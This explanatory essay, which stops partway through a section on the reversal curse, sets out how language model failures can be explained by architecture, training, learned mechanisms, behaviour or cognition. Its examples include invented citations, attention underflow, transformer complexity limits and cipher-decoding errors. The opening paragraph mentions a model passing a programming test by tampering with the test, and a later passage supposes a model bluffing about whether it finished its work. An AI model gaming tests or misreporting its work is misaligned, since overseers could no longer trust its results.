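# Explaining language model failures: architecture and training versus behaviour and cognition

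## What counts as a failure, and in what terms can it be described?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants run on models of this kind. They can handle a wide range of tasks, but they also fail in ways that many users now recognise. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word, cite an article that nobody wrote, or pass a programming test by tampering with the test. Some people explain these failures in terms of the network and how its developers trained it, while others talk about what the model does, knows or wants. The vocabulary people use affects where they expect further failures, how they try to fix them and whom they hold responsible.

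### One invented citation

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for research on sleep and memory in teenagers. One of the references in the reply is an article by Harmon and Weiss, "Sleep spindles and verbal recall in adolescents", with a year, a volume, page numbers and the name of a real journal. The article does not exist. There are at least five ways to describe what happened.

One way to describe a failure is by *architecture*, the fixed design of the network and its interfaces. For example, a model writes a reference piece by piece, and unless it is connected to a search tool, no part of the design checks the result against a catalogue. This is true of every model with this design, whatever text it was trained on.

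A *training-level explanation* attributes a failure to the data, objective or rewards that shaped the model. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains invented citations this way. Training a model to predict the next fragment favours fluent, plausible text over accuracy, and later training on human feedback can worsen the problem if it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident answers.

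A *learned mechanism* is a computation inside one particular trained model. For example, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) traces errors in the separate fields of a citation to specific neurons. Another model with the same architecture may not have such neurons.

A *behavioural description* states which outputs follow which inputs and makes no claim about the model's internal workings. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted the bad citations of several models and classed only 6% as outright fabrications; 31% were near misses of real works, and 58.3% fell into a group labelled "probable real". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, and classed 66% as total fabrications. These counts need not conflict, because the first covers what models put out and the second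 covers what authors and reviewers failed to catch. A behavioural description is only as general as its sample. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also infers, because most of the bad citations were distortions, that models retrieve part of a record and reconstruct the rest badly. That may well be right, but a count of outputs cannot establish a hypothesis about a model's internal workings.

Finally, a *cognitive description* uses terms such as belief, goal, confusion or deception. It might say that the chatbot had no idea what to cite and bluffed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had fabricated but accurately recalled who wrote the real ones. The models may have known which references were real. The pattern could also arise because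 a much-repeated reference leaves one highly likely continuation, while an invented one leaves many less likely ones.

All five descriptions can be true of Harmon and Weiss at once.

### From text to output

Understanding the first three descriptions requires an outline of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, chunks that are often parts of words. Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers the network can process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how these numbers then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts.

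Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, scales the resulting scores, and turns them into weights that add up to one. The position then receives a weighted sum of the values. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The other part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), applies the same transformation to each position separately, and much of the fact retrieval seems to happen there.

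Neither part replaces what was there before. Each adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far, which is why researchers can try to work out what each component contributed.

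After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token, and the cycle repeats. The same probabilities can therefore produce a real article one time and Harmon and Weiss the next, in answer to the same question.

The architecture fixes the form of these computations, and training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in them. In pretraining, developers run the network over vast amounts of text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, they use examples, preferences or rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Users can easily see the difference this makes. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) contrasts models that have only been pretrained, which drift between voices and personalities, with the much steadier assistants that companies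 release.

Researchers who study learned mechanisms rely mainly on three methods. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Even showing that the information is present requires good controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many badly controlled probes appeared to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. *Ablation* means removing or zeroing an internal component to see what changes in the output. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Ablation and steering are interventions, so they can give causal evidence, though not a complete account. Barez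 and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be one of several ways the model represents refusal.

### A failure needs a norm

The weights turned the student's question into probabilities and the sampler drew from them, just as they do when the answer is right, so nothing in this outline makes Harmon and Weiss a mistake. Calling the result a failure requires a standard from outside this process, such as a task, a designer's intention or a user's expectation.

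Philosophers of computing have studied this point under the name "miscomputation". Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, holds that a system miscomputes when it computes in a way that violates a norm for what it should be computing. A machine with a dead battery does not miscompute, since it computes nothing. An account of miscomputation therefore has to explain what the system is actually computing, what it should be computing, and how the two can differ. On Tucker's view they can easily differ, because the system's internal structure determines what it computes, while the norm depends at least partly on something outside the system, such as the designer's intentions or the system's role in a larger whole. If an engineer means to build a device for one function and by mistake builds it for another, the device miscomputes even though every part of it works.

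Tucker adds in a footnote that if conflicting norms can apply to one device, it may miscompute by one norm but not by another. This is normal for language models. The Harmon and Weiss reference may be an excellent output by the pretraining objective, which rewards probable text, but it is a failure by the standards of a developer trying to build an honest assistant. The same string would have been a success if a novelist had asked for a fake reference to put in a character's bibliography. Norms also differ in strictness. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with wrong details. A wrong page number is unacceptable to a copy editor but tolerable to a reader who only wants to find the article.

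Sampling adds a complication that Tucker deliberately avoids by considering only computations with a guaranteed output. If a model gives a false reference once in fifty tries, we can judge that single output against a norm, or judge the model against a norm for how often it errs. A developer who promises fewer invented citations has accepted a norm about error rates, while the student who copied out Harmon and Weiss cares about the single output.

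Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that miscomputation does not exist. His example is a circuit component that should compute AND but, after some physical change, computes OR. Dewhurst agrees that the component is faulty but holds that it computes correctly, because it still follows the rule embodied in its present structure. On this view, what people call miscomputation is either a hardware fault or an error by a designer, manufacturer, programmer or user. Fresco and Shagrir pose a related dilemma in *The Challenge of Miscomputation*. If a system counts as computing only when it meets the norm of computing a specific function, then a system that deviates is not computing, and so cannot miscompute. If the norm is merely to compute some function, the deviating system meets it, and again there is no miscomputation. The dilemma applies to theories that use the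 norm to decide whether a system is computing at all, which Tucker's does not. For language models, it matters little whether we use the word "miscomputation", since Tucker and Dewhurst both deny that a system's internal workings alone can show that it has made an error.

The kind of error matters more. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) draw on a distinction between errors of functioning, where a system departs from its design in operation, and errors of design, which are attributed to the producer, an outside agent. The Harmon and Weiss case looks like an error of design, since no chip failed. But the scheme depends on the producer writing a specification, then an algorithm, then the code, so that one can ask at which stage the mistake was made. Developers of a language model write the architecture and the training procedure, but an optimisation process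 sets the weights, so no line of code contains the error.

Petricek notes in *Miscomputation in Software Development* that malfunction depends on a specification outside the program. Large software systems rarely have a complete specification, and an assistant that accepts any request in ordinary language is even further from having one. Two people may therefore agree on everything the assistant did and still disagree about whether it failed.

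### Marr's levels, and where they blur

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, perhaps decimal, and follows steps such as adding the lowest digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps. The computational level supplies the standard for failure, because nobody could say that the register had got a sum wrong without knowing that it is there to add. The paper also lists what counts as success or failure among the computational-level questions about deception in AI systems.

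Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They start at the computational level because developers write the training objective explicitly, so it is the best-understood thing about these systems. From the objective, one can predict that a model will do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. GPT-4 showed this pattern when it decoded messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

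At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow from experimental psychology and infer a model's representations from its patterns of error. For example, models that take images as well as text mix up the colours and shapes of several objects much as people do in memory experiments, especially when the objects share features. This suggests that the models process the objects in parallel using shared representations. Ku and colleagues place the study of artificial neurons and circuits (groups of components that together carry out some function) at the implementation level.

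Another distinction from cognitive science is between competence, which is having a capacity, and performance, which is showing it under particular conditions. A failure may result from the phrasing of the question, so one bad answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The levels are harder to separate in language models than in the cash register example. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models and says that any choice of boundaries needs an argument. A longer text by Angelou, also titled *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, places circuits at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for hardware such as processors and memory. The same ablation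 experiment is therefore about the algorithm for Angelou but about the implementation for Ku and colleagues. Angelou also places an analysis of the transformer architecture at the computational level, whereas Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, places the architecture at the implementation level.

The level of description can change a finding, though sometimes it only affects how results are labelled. Researchers had disagreed about whether different networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of that disagreement to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. It reports that the networks have different circuits but share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

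Marr's levels complement each other, so a correct account at one level does not by itself displace an account at another. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses this point against the argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it "just" multiplies matrices or predicts tokens. By the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would show that people have no beliefs. Rejecting the argument leaves open whether models have beliefs.

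### Three things that "mechanistic" can mean

People arguing about AI failures often contrast psychological explanations with "mechanistic" ones, but researchers use the word "mechanistic" loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four senses. The narrowest requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network, a broader one covers any inspection of its internals, and the other two depend more on which research community did the work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to give a continuous causal chain without unexplained gaps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

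The most damaging ambiguity for anyone explaining a failure is that explanations can all sound mechanistic while being about different things. "It has no catalogue to consult" is about the architecture, "its makers trained it to produce likely text" is about the training, and "these neurons distort the author field" is about a learned mechanism. Someone can accept any one of these explanations while rejecting the others.

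Kelly's example is the phrase "pattern matching", which describes the training objective fairly well but which people then use as though it described the system that training produced. Kelly compares this to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but leaves out why the river runs where it does. It is just as common to mistake a learned mechanism for a property of the architecture. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model, they typically do not know whether it exists in the next larger version, in a copy trained from a different random start, or at an earlier point in the same training run. Saying "transformers work this way" on such evidence attributes to the architecture something that one set of weights happened to learn.

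### Five inferences

People usually want a description of a failure because it *licenses* further conclusions, meaning that anyone who accepts the description is entitled to draw them. Five kinds of conclusion matter most, and the invented citation shows how much they can differ.

The explanation for a model's invented references affects which other failures we should expect. If the architecture is at fault, every model of that design that cannot look things up should invent references, as well as court cases and web addresses. If the rewards in post-training are at fault, confident guessing should appear on many topics, but only in models trained with similar rewards. If the cause is a mechanism in a few neurons, we can't predict anything about other models until someone has looked for it in them. If the model tends to bluff, it might bluff about anything, including whether it has finished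 a piece of work.

Whether a failure will persist depends on its cause. One caused by a limit in the model's design should persist despite more data and training, whereas one caused by a bad incentive could disappear with the next release. Observed behaviour alone supports only a cautious guess that failures in the near future will resemble those in the sample.

The choice of remedy also depends on how the failure is described. To reduce false references, a developer might connect the model to a bibliographic database, change the rewards, or edit the components responsible. The cognitive description suggests telling the model to admit when it is unsure. A remedy that works is only weak evidence for the diagnosis, since a database would reduce false references whatever their cause. Conversely, Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee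 reliable control over the behaviour.

The evidence needed also depends on how the failure is described. Testing a claim about architecture requires comparing models that differ in design and as little else as possible. Claims about training need the same kind of comparison, but between models that differ in their data or rewards. Claims about learned mechanisms need ablation and steering experiments. It is less clear what would support the claim that the model bluffed. Calling the failure a bluff should at least let us predict something that the plainer descriptions do not, for example that the model fabricates fewer references when told that someone will check them.

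Finally, how a failure is explained affects who seems responsible for it. An explanation by architecture or training suggests that the company that built the model is responsible. An explanation by usage suggests that it is the student who did not look the article up, or the university that recommended the tool. "It lied to me" suggests that it is the model itself, but Dewhurst's candidates are only the designer, the manufacturer, the programmer and the end user, and Floridi and colleagues likewise trace design errors to an agent outside the system.

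## What follows if a failure comes from the architecture?

If a failure comes from the architecture, every model of that design will have it, and only a change of design will remove it. No other description of a failure supports conclusions this strong, and people often draw them from weak evidence, such as a chatbot getting the same puzzle wrong several times. Justifying them requires an argument from the design to the failure that doesn't depend on what any particular model learned. Researchers have made such arguments, but most establish something narrower than the failure people wanted to explain.

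### A numerical fault in position encoding

Attention compares tokens mainly by content, so designers add a position encoding to tell the network where each token stands. One such scheme is ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases". It subtracts a penalty from each attention score, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two tokens. For a query q at position i and a key k at an earlier position j, the score in one attention head is

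score = q·k/√d − m(i − j)

where d is the length of the key vector and m is a slope that the designers fix for each head. A head with a steep slope concentrates on nearby tokens, and one with a flat slope can draw on distant ones. The network then takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total to get the attention weights.

Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, worked out what this does on a real computer. The exponential of a large negative number is tiny, and a machine that stores numbers with limited precision eventually rounds it to zero. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, that happens at about −92.19. The penalty grows without limit, so for every head there is a distance beyond which the attention weight is exactly zero. If ε is the part of the score that comes from content and τ is the threshold, that distance is

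Δ = ⌈(ε − τ)/m⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take ε as zero and use the standard slopes for a model with 16 heads, which run from 2^−0.5 down to 2^−8. The steepest head then goes "blind" at 124 tokens and the flattest at 22,358. These published distances rest on a slightly more cautious threshold of −87.34, where the stored numbers start to lose precision. With −92.19 they would be 131 and about 23,600.

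This argument justifies the strong conclusions, at least about the zeros, because it doesn't depend on the training data. Training can change ε, and with it the distance at which the penalty crosses the threshold, but the penalty still grows linearly and will cross the threshold if the text is long enough. The team could therefore predict what they would find in models that other people had trained. In the three they checked, BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT, the share of zeroed weights closely followed the calculated curve. Most current models use a different position encoding, RoPE, and don't have this particular fault.

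Whether the zeros do any harm is a separate question. To find out, the team trained small models of 148 million parameters (weights) and tried four fixes, alone and in combination:

- clamping, which stops the penalty from going below −87;
- explicit slopes, which spread the blindness distances over a chosen range;
- log-scaled distances, which replace the distance with its logarithm and push the first blind spot from 124 tokens to about 4 × 10^53;
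- soft capping, which limits the part of the score that comes from content.

Clamping is the cleanest test because it removes the underflow and changes almost nothing else. It made no measurable difference on standard benchmarks or when the models had to retrieve a password or a fact from a long text. The lost weights would have been close to zero anyway, and information from a distant token can probably still arrive through nearer tokens over several layers.

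On texts longer than those in training, log-scaled distances with matching slopes raised the score for retrieving a password from 0.05 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Clamping alone did not help, so the gain probably came from how these changes distribute attention over near and far tokens. Another configuration kept every head from going blind within the 2,048 tokens of the training length. It was better than standard ALiBi at retrieving passwords there but worse at finding a fact in a document, scoring 0.46 against 0.65. So the zero weights that the design guarantees do not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. They might still harm larger models, since a weight of exactly zero passes no learning signal back during training, but Schröder and colleagues did not test this.

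Ordinary programming errors can look very similar to architectural failures from the outside. In *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected 555 faults from 96 software projects and found that about half involved attention. In one, a language model called BERT reused stored results from earlier text, but the code failed to update the relative positions of the new tokens. The model then computed the wrong attention weights without any error message. A user might well conclude that the architecture can't handle longer inputs, even though a programmer could fix the code without changing the architecture.

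### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The best-known claims about what transformers cannot do are theorems, and many of them concern PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that this is in a sense the most sensitive function of bits, because flipping any one of them changes the answer.

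Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, first considered "hard" attention, in which each head looks only at the position with the highest score. In the proof, Hahn sets a small share of the bits to values that make the heads look at those bits and ignore almost all the others. The output then depends on no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the correct answer but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some strings.

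Hahn proved a weaker result for real transformers, which use "soft" attention that averages over all positions. Changing one symbol among n shifts the final activations by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. As strings get longer, the model's predictions for even and odd strings therefore become harder to tell apart, and its confidence falls towards chance. The model can still be right every time, but only by a tiny margin. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises PARITY with perfect accuracy. They also restored its confidence with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activations.

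*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a more general limit. If the number of layers is fixed and the network stores each number with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Intuitively, a transformer processes all positions in parallel, which makes it fast to train, but a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence. One pass should therefore fail on large enough systems of linear equations, for example. Higher precision does not seem to remove the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

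These theorems hold for every possible setting of the weights, so no amount of training could get round them. But the conclusion about linear equations also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length. Most complexity theorists believe this, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that it is still an open question.

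The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not tell us at what length a given model will start to fail. Hahn notes that for any maximum length there is a transformer that gets every shorter string right, and warns against treating the results as conclusive about real systems. Actual hardware stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers limited in this way fall into a still weaker class, AC⁰, which does not contain MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits in a string are 1s. Yet when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on MAJORITY with strings of up to 32 bits, some of them still solved it at 256 bits. The impossibility result is correct, but we cannot use it to predict whether a model will fail on strings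 of that length.

### What changes when the model can write down its steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to a single pass, and they state that it does not cover a model that reads its own output. Chatbots do this routinely. Suppose a model has to find the parity of 1011 and writes a running tally after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so each pass has little to compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that without written steps, the network's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence, whereas with T written steps it can do about T.

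How much intermediate steps help depends on how many the model can take. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that they add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning any language that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. This includes PARITY, which needs only two states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including the linear equations that were out of reach without them. These positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified layer normalisation, and they show only that suitable weights exist. A polynomial number of passes through a large model may also take too much computation to be practical.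 Even so, a claim that transformers cannot solve a problem is incomplete unless it specifies how much the model may write before it answers.

### Do errors inevitably accumulate?

Written steps make the output longer, and according to a well-known argument length is itself the problem. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument in 2023 in a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer off the path of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

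P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun held that training can make e smaller but cannot get rid of the problem, so models must stop being autoregressive, that is, stop producing each token from the ones before it. In September 2025 LeCun was still calling such models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The calculation is correct given its assumptions. With an error rate of e = 0.001 per token, the chance of success is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) identifies three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most. If the model catches and corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001, and the chance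 of success at 10,000 tokens rises to about 90%. The length at which the model succeeds half the time rises from roughly 700 tokens to 70,000.

An autoregressive model cannot delete a token once it has written it, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If the final answer is right, the earlier error does no harm. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes this reply to the claim that models cannot recover from errors. Some researchers still deny that recovery is possible. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error, which is true only in the sense that the written tokens remain.

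The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But when errors are not independent, models do not always do better than the assumption predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) used repetitive tasks with one correct output and found that errors accumulated faster than independence predicts past a certain length, typically between 10 and 300.

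*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives evidence on the other side. Error rates sometimes fall partway through a piece of reasoning, and taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy, which the paper argues could not happen if errors compounded uniformly. The voting result is weaker evidence than it looks, because voting can help even when errors are independent, since correct answers agree with each other while wrong ones tend to differ. It does require a fair share of the attempts to succeed, so it would not help at a success rate of 0.005%.

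By late 2026, the prediction could be compared with measurements. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work.

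These results are consistent with the formula. Halving the rate of uncorrected errors doubles the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so we would expect the horizon to keep doubling if that rate kept halving. But the results count against inferring from the formula that autoregressive models are doomed, because the models became able to do longer tasks while remaining autoregressive.

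A proof from 2026 shows how much correction can achieve. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Errors did not build up over that length because the checker rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. Without correction, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error in each line would leave only about a 1 in 10^74 chance of getting the whole proof right.

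Few tasks have a checker as reliable as Lean. METR finds that models are also improving on hard-to-score work, but its 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. LeCun's formula is still a reasonable warning about uncorrected errors in a long report that nobody verifies, but people can reduce such errors with tests, tools and reviewers without replacing the architecture.

### Cannot represent, has not learned, does not express

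People who say that a model "can't" do something may be making any of three claims. The first is that the architecture cannot represent the solution with any setting of its weights, which is a limit on what theorists call expressivity. The second is that suitable weights exist but training has not found them. The third is that this model has the ability but does not show it under the conditions of the test, which is the distinction between competence and performance again. A wrong answer is compatible with all three. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) therefore warns against inferring an architectural impossibility from a behavioural failure, and against assuming that a trained model has learned everything its architecture allows. Boman also points out that splitting words into tokens does not make counting letters impossible, since a model could store the letter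 counts of each token and add them up.

Altabaa and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for treating these claims separately. They took seven theories of what transformers can do, derived predictions for 19 tasks, and compared them with the performance of small transformers that they trained from scratch and five pretrained language models. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. This is less impressive for the pretrained models, because with step-by-step reasoning switched off, they reliably handled only two of the 17 tasks in that comparison at the largest size. Predicting failure every time would have been right on 15 tasks, while the best of the seven theories was right on 12.

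A theory can also predict a failure correctly and be wrong about the cause. Several of the theories classify PARITY as hard because transformers supposedly cannot represent it. The small transformers did fail, but they failed even on their training examples. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 examples, they got between 49.7% and 59.1% right, which is close to guessing. There are only 256 such strings, and by Hahn's own observation some transformer can classify all of them, so the obstacle must be in the training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) attributes it to the shape of the error surface. When every input bit matters, the good solutions lie in very steep, narrow valleys where a small change in the weights spoils them, so training has trouble finding them.

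By contrast, small transformers trained on MAJORITY solved it at lengths they had never seen, even though the pretrained models failed as the strings got longer. The difference must come from something other than the architecture, such as tokenization, the training data, or the need to learn many tasks at once. Anyone who had tested only the pretrained models might have blamed the architecture.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size up to 128, although binary addition was still among the exceptions. A test without reasoning would have accurately measured what the model could do immediately, but it would have badly understated what the model could do for a user who let it reason.

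The architecture can also change the odds that training finds a good solution without making one impossible. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding on a task with nested brackets of one type. Only one combination learned a solution that still worked at eight times the training length, and only in one of five runs. If an architectural explanation means only that the design changed these odds, it gives us a reason to try another design, but it doesn't show that every model with the old design will fail.

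When a model has not learned something, changing the training may be enough. The small transformers could not learn to determine whether a graph contained a particular edge when they got feedback only on the final answer. They could learn it when Altabaa and colleagues gave them feedback on every edge, without changing the architecture.

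## What follows if a failure comes from training?

Explaining a failure by architecture ("Transformers can't do that") leads to different expectations than explaining it by training ("it was only trained to predict text"). If a failure comes from training, changing the data or objective should make it shrink, grow or move to other inputs, even if the architecture stays the same. Models with different architectures should also fail on similar inputs if they were trained on the same text in the same way.

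A training-level explanation can also be more useful than an architectural one for predicting where a failure will occur. For example, facts about a model's training text might imply that it will decode one cipher better than another equally simple one, whereas no theorem about transformers implies this.

### Predicting errors from the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method in *Embers of Autoregression*. They started from what a language model is trained to do, which is predict the next word of Internet text. They worked out what mistakes a system shaped by that training should make on other tasks, then tested for them. They call the approach teleological, from the Greek word for goal, and compare it to reasoning in biology. For example, Clark's nutcrackers are birds that store thousands of seeds and retrieve them months later, so one would expect them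 to have good spatial memory. They outperform scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds, on spatial memory tests.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, one shifts every letter back, and the procedure is the same whatever the message says. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why models should nevertheless do better when the answer is likely text:

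P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. But a network's estimate of the fit is rarely perfect. If it rates the correct but odd sentence as a six times better fit than a near miss, and the near miss is a hundred times more common, the near miss scores higher overall. The argument holds even if the network doesn't calculate the two factors separately, as long as it behaves roughly as if it did.

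The test used rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in improbable words of the same length to make a less likely set ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of those sentences to make an even less likely one. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 51% on the likely sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones.

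The choice of cipher mattered too. Rot-13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but wrong. McCoy and colleagues also predicted that the input's likelihood would matter less than the output's. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones. The older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the two.

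Architecture alone does not easily explain these contrasts. If a network's design made it bad at shifting letters, it should be bad at shifting them in both likely and unlikely sentences. Tokenization is not a good explanation either, because the substituted words had the same number of tokens as the originals, and GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of single-token words. But the most direct test of the role of training would have been to train a model on text in which a shift of 12 was the common cipher. McCoy and colleagues instead varied the questions and inferred that role from the pattern of errors. They also claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible.

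### Reasoning models and later tests

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the decoding task, o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but o1 still did worse when the answer was unlikely, and it also used more reasoning tokens in those cases.

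The difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared at first. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters, though it needed far more tokens. But the tasks may just have become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

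Other researchers have since found related patterns. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models handled ciphers better when the plain text was made of English words rather than nonsense words. With English text and a shift of 3, the classic Caesar cipher, GPT-4o was about equally accurate on the first, second and third letters. This was not true in any other condition, so it may have memorised that cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically generated instructions helped models more on uncommon shifts than on common ones.

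In the newest experiment, from *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), models have to name the shift that produced a given string. The strings contain no meaningful evidence for any answer, so the replies should show which shifts a model favours by default. If the training-level explanation is right, the replies should cluster on shifts that are common in text, such as 1, 3 and 13. Replies spread evenly across the shifts would count against it.

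GPT-4 and o1 are no longer current, so we cannot infer from their accuracies how well today's models decode ciphers. McCoy and colleagues mention that a model might avoid the problem by writing and running a short program instead of decoding the letters itself.

### The reversal curse

Researchers disagreed much more about the level of another failure. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (that is, trained it further) on facts about fictitious people. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

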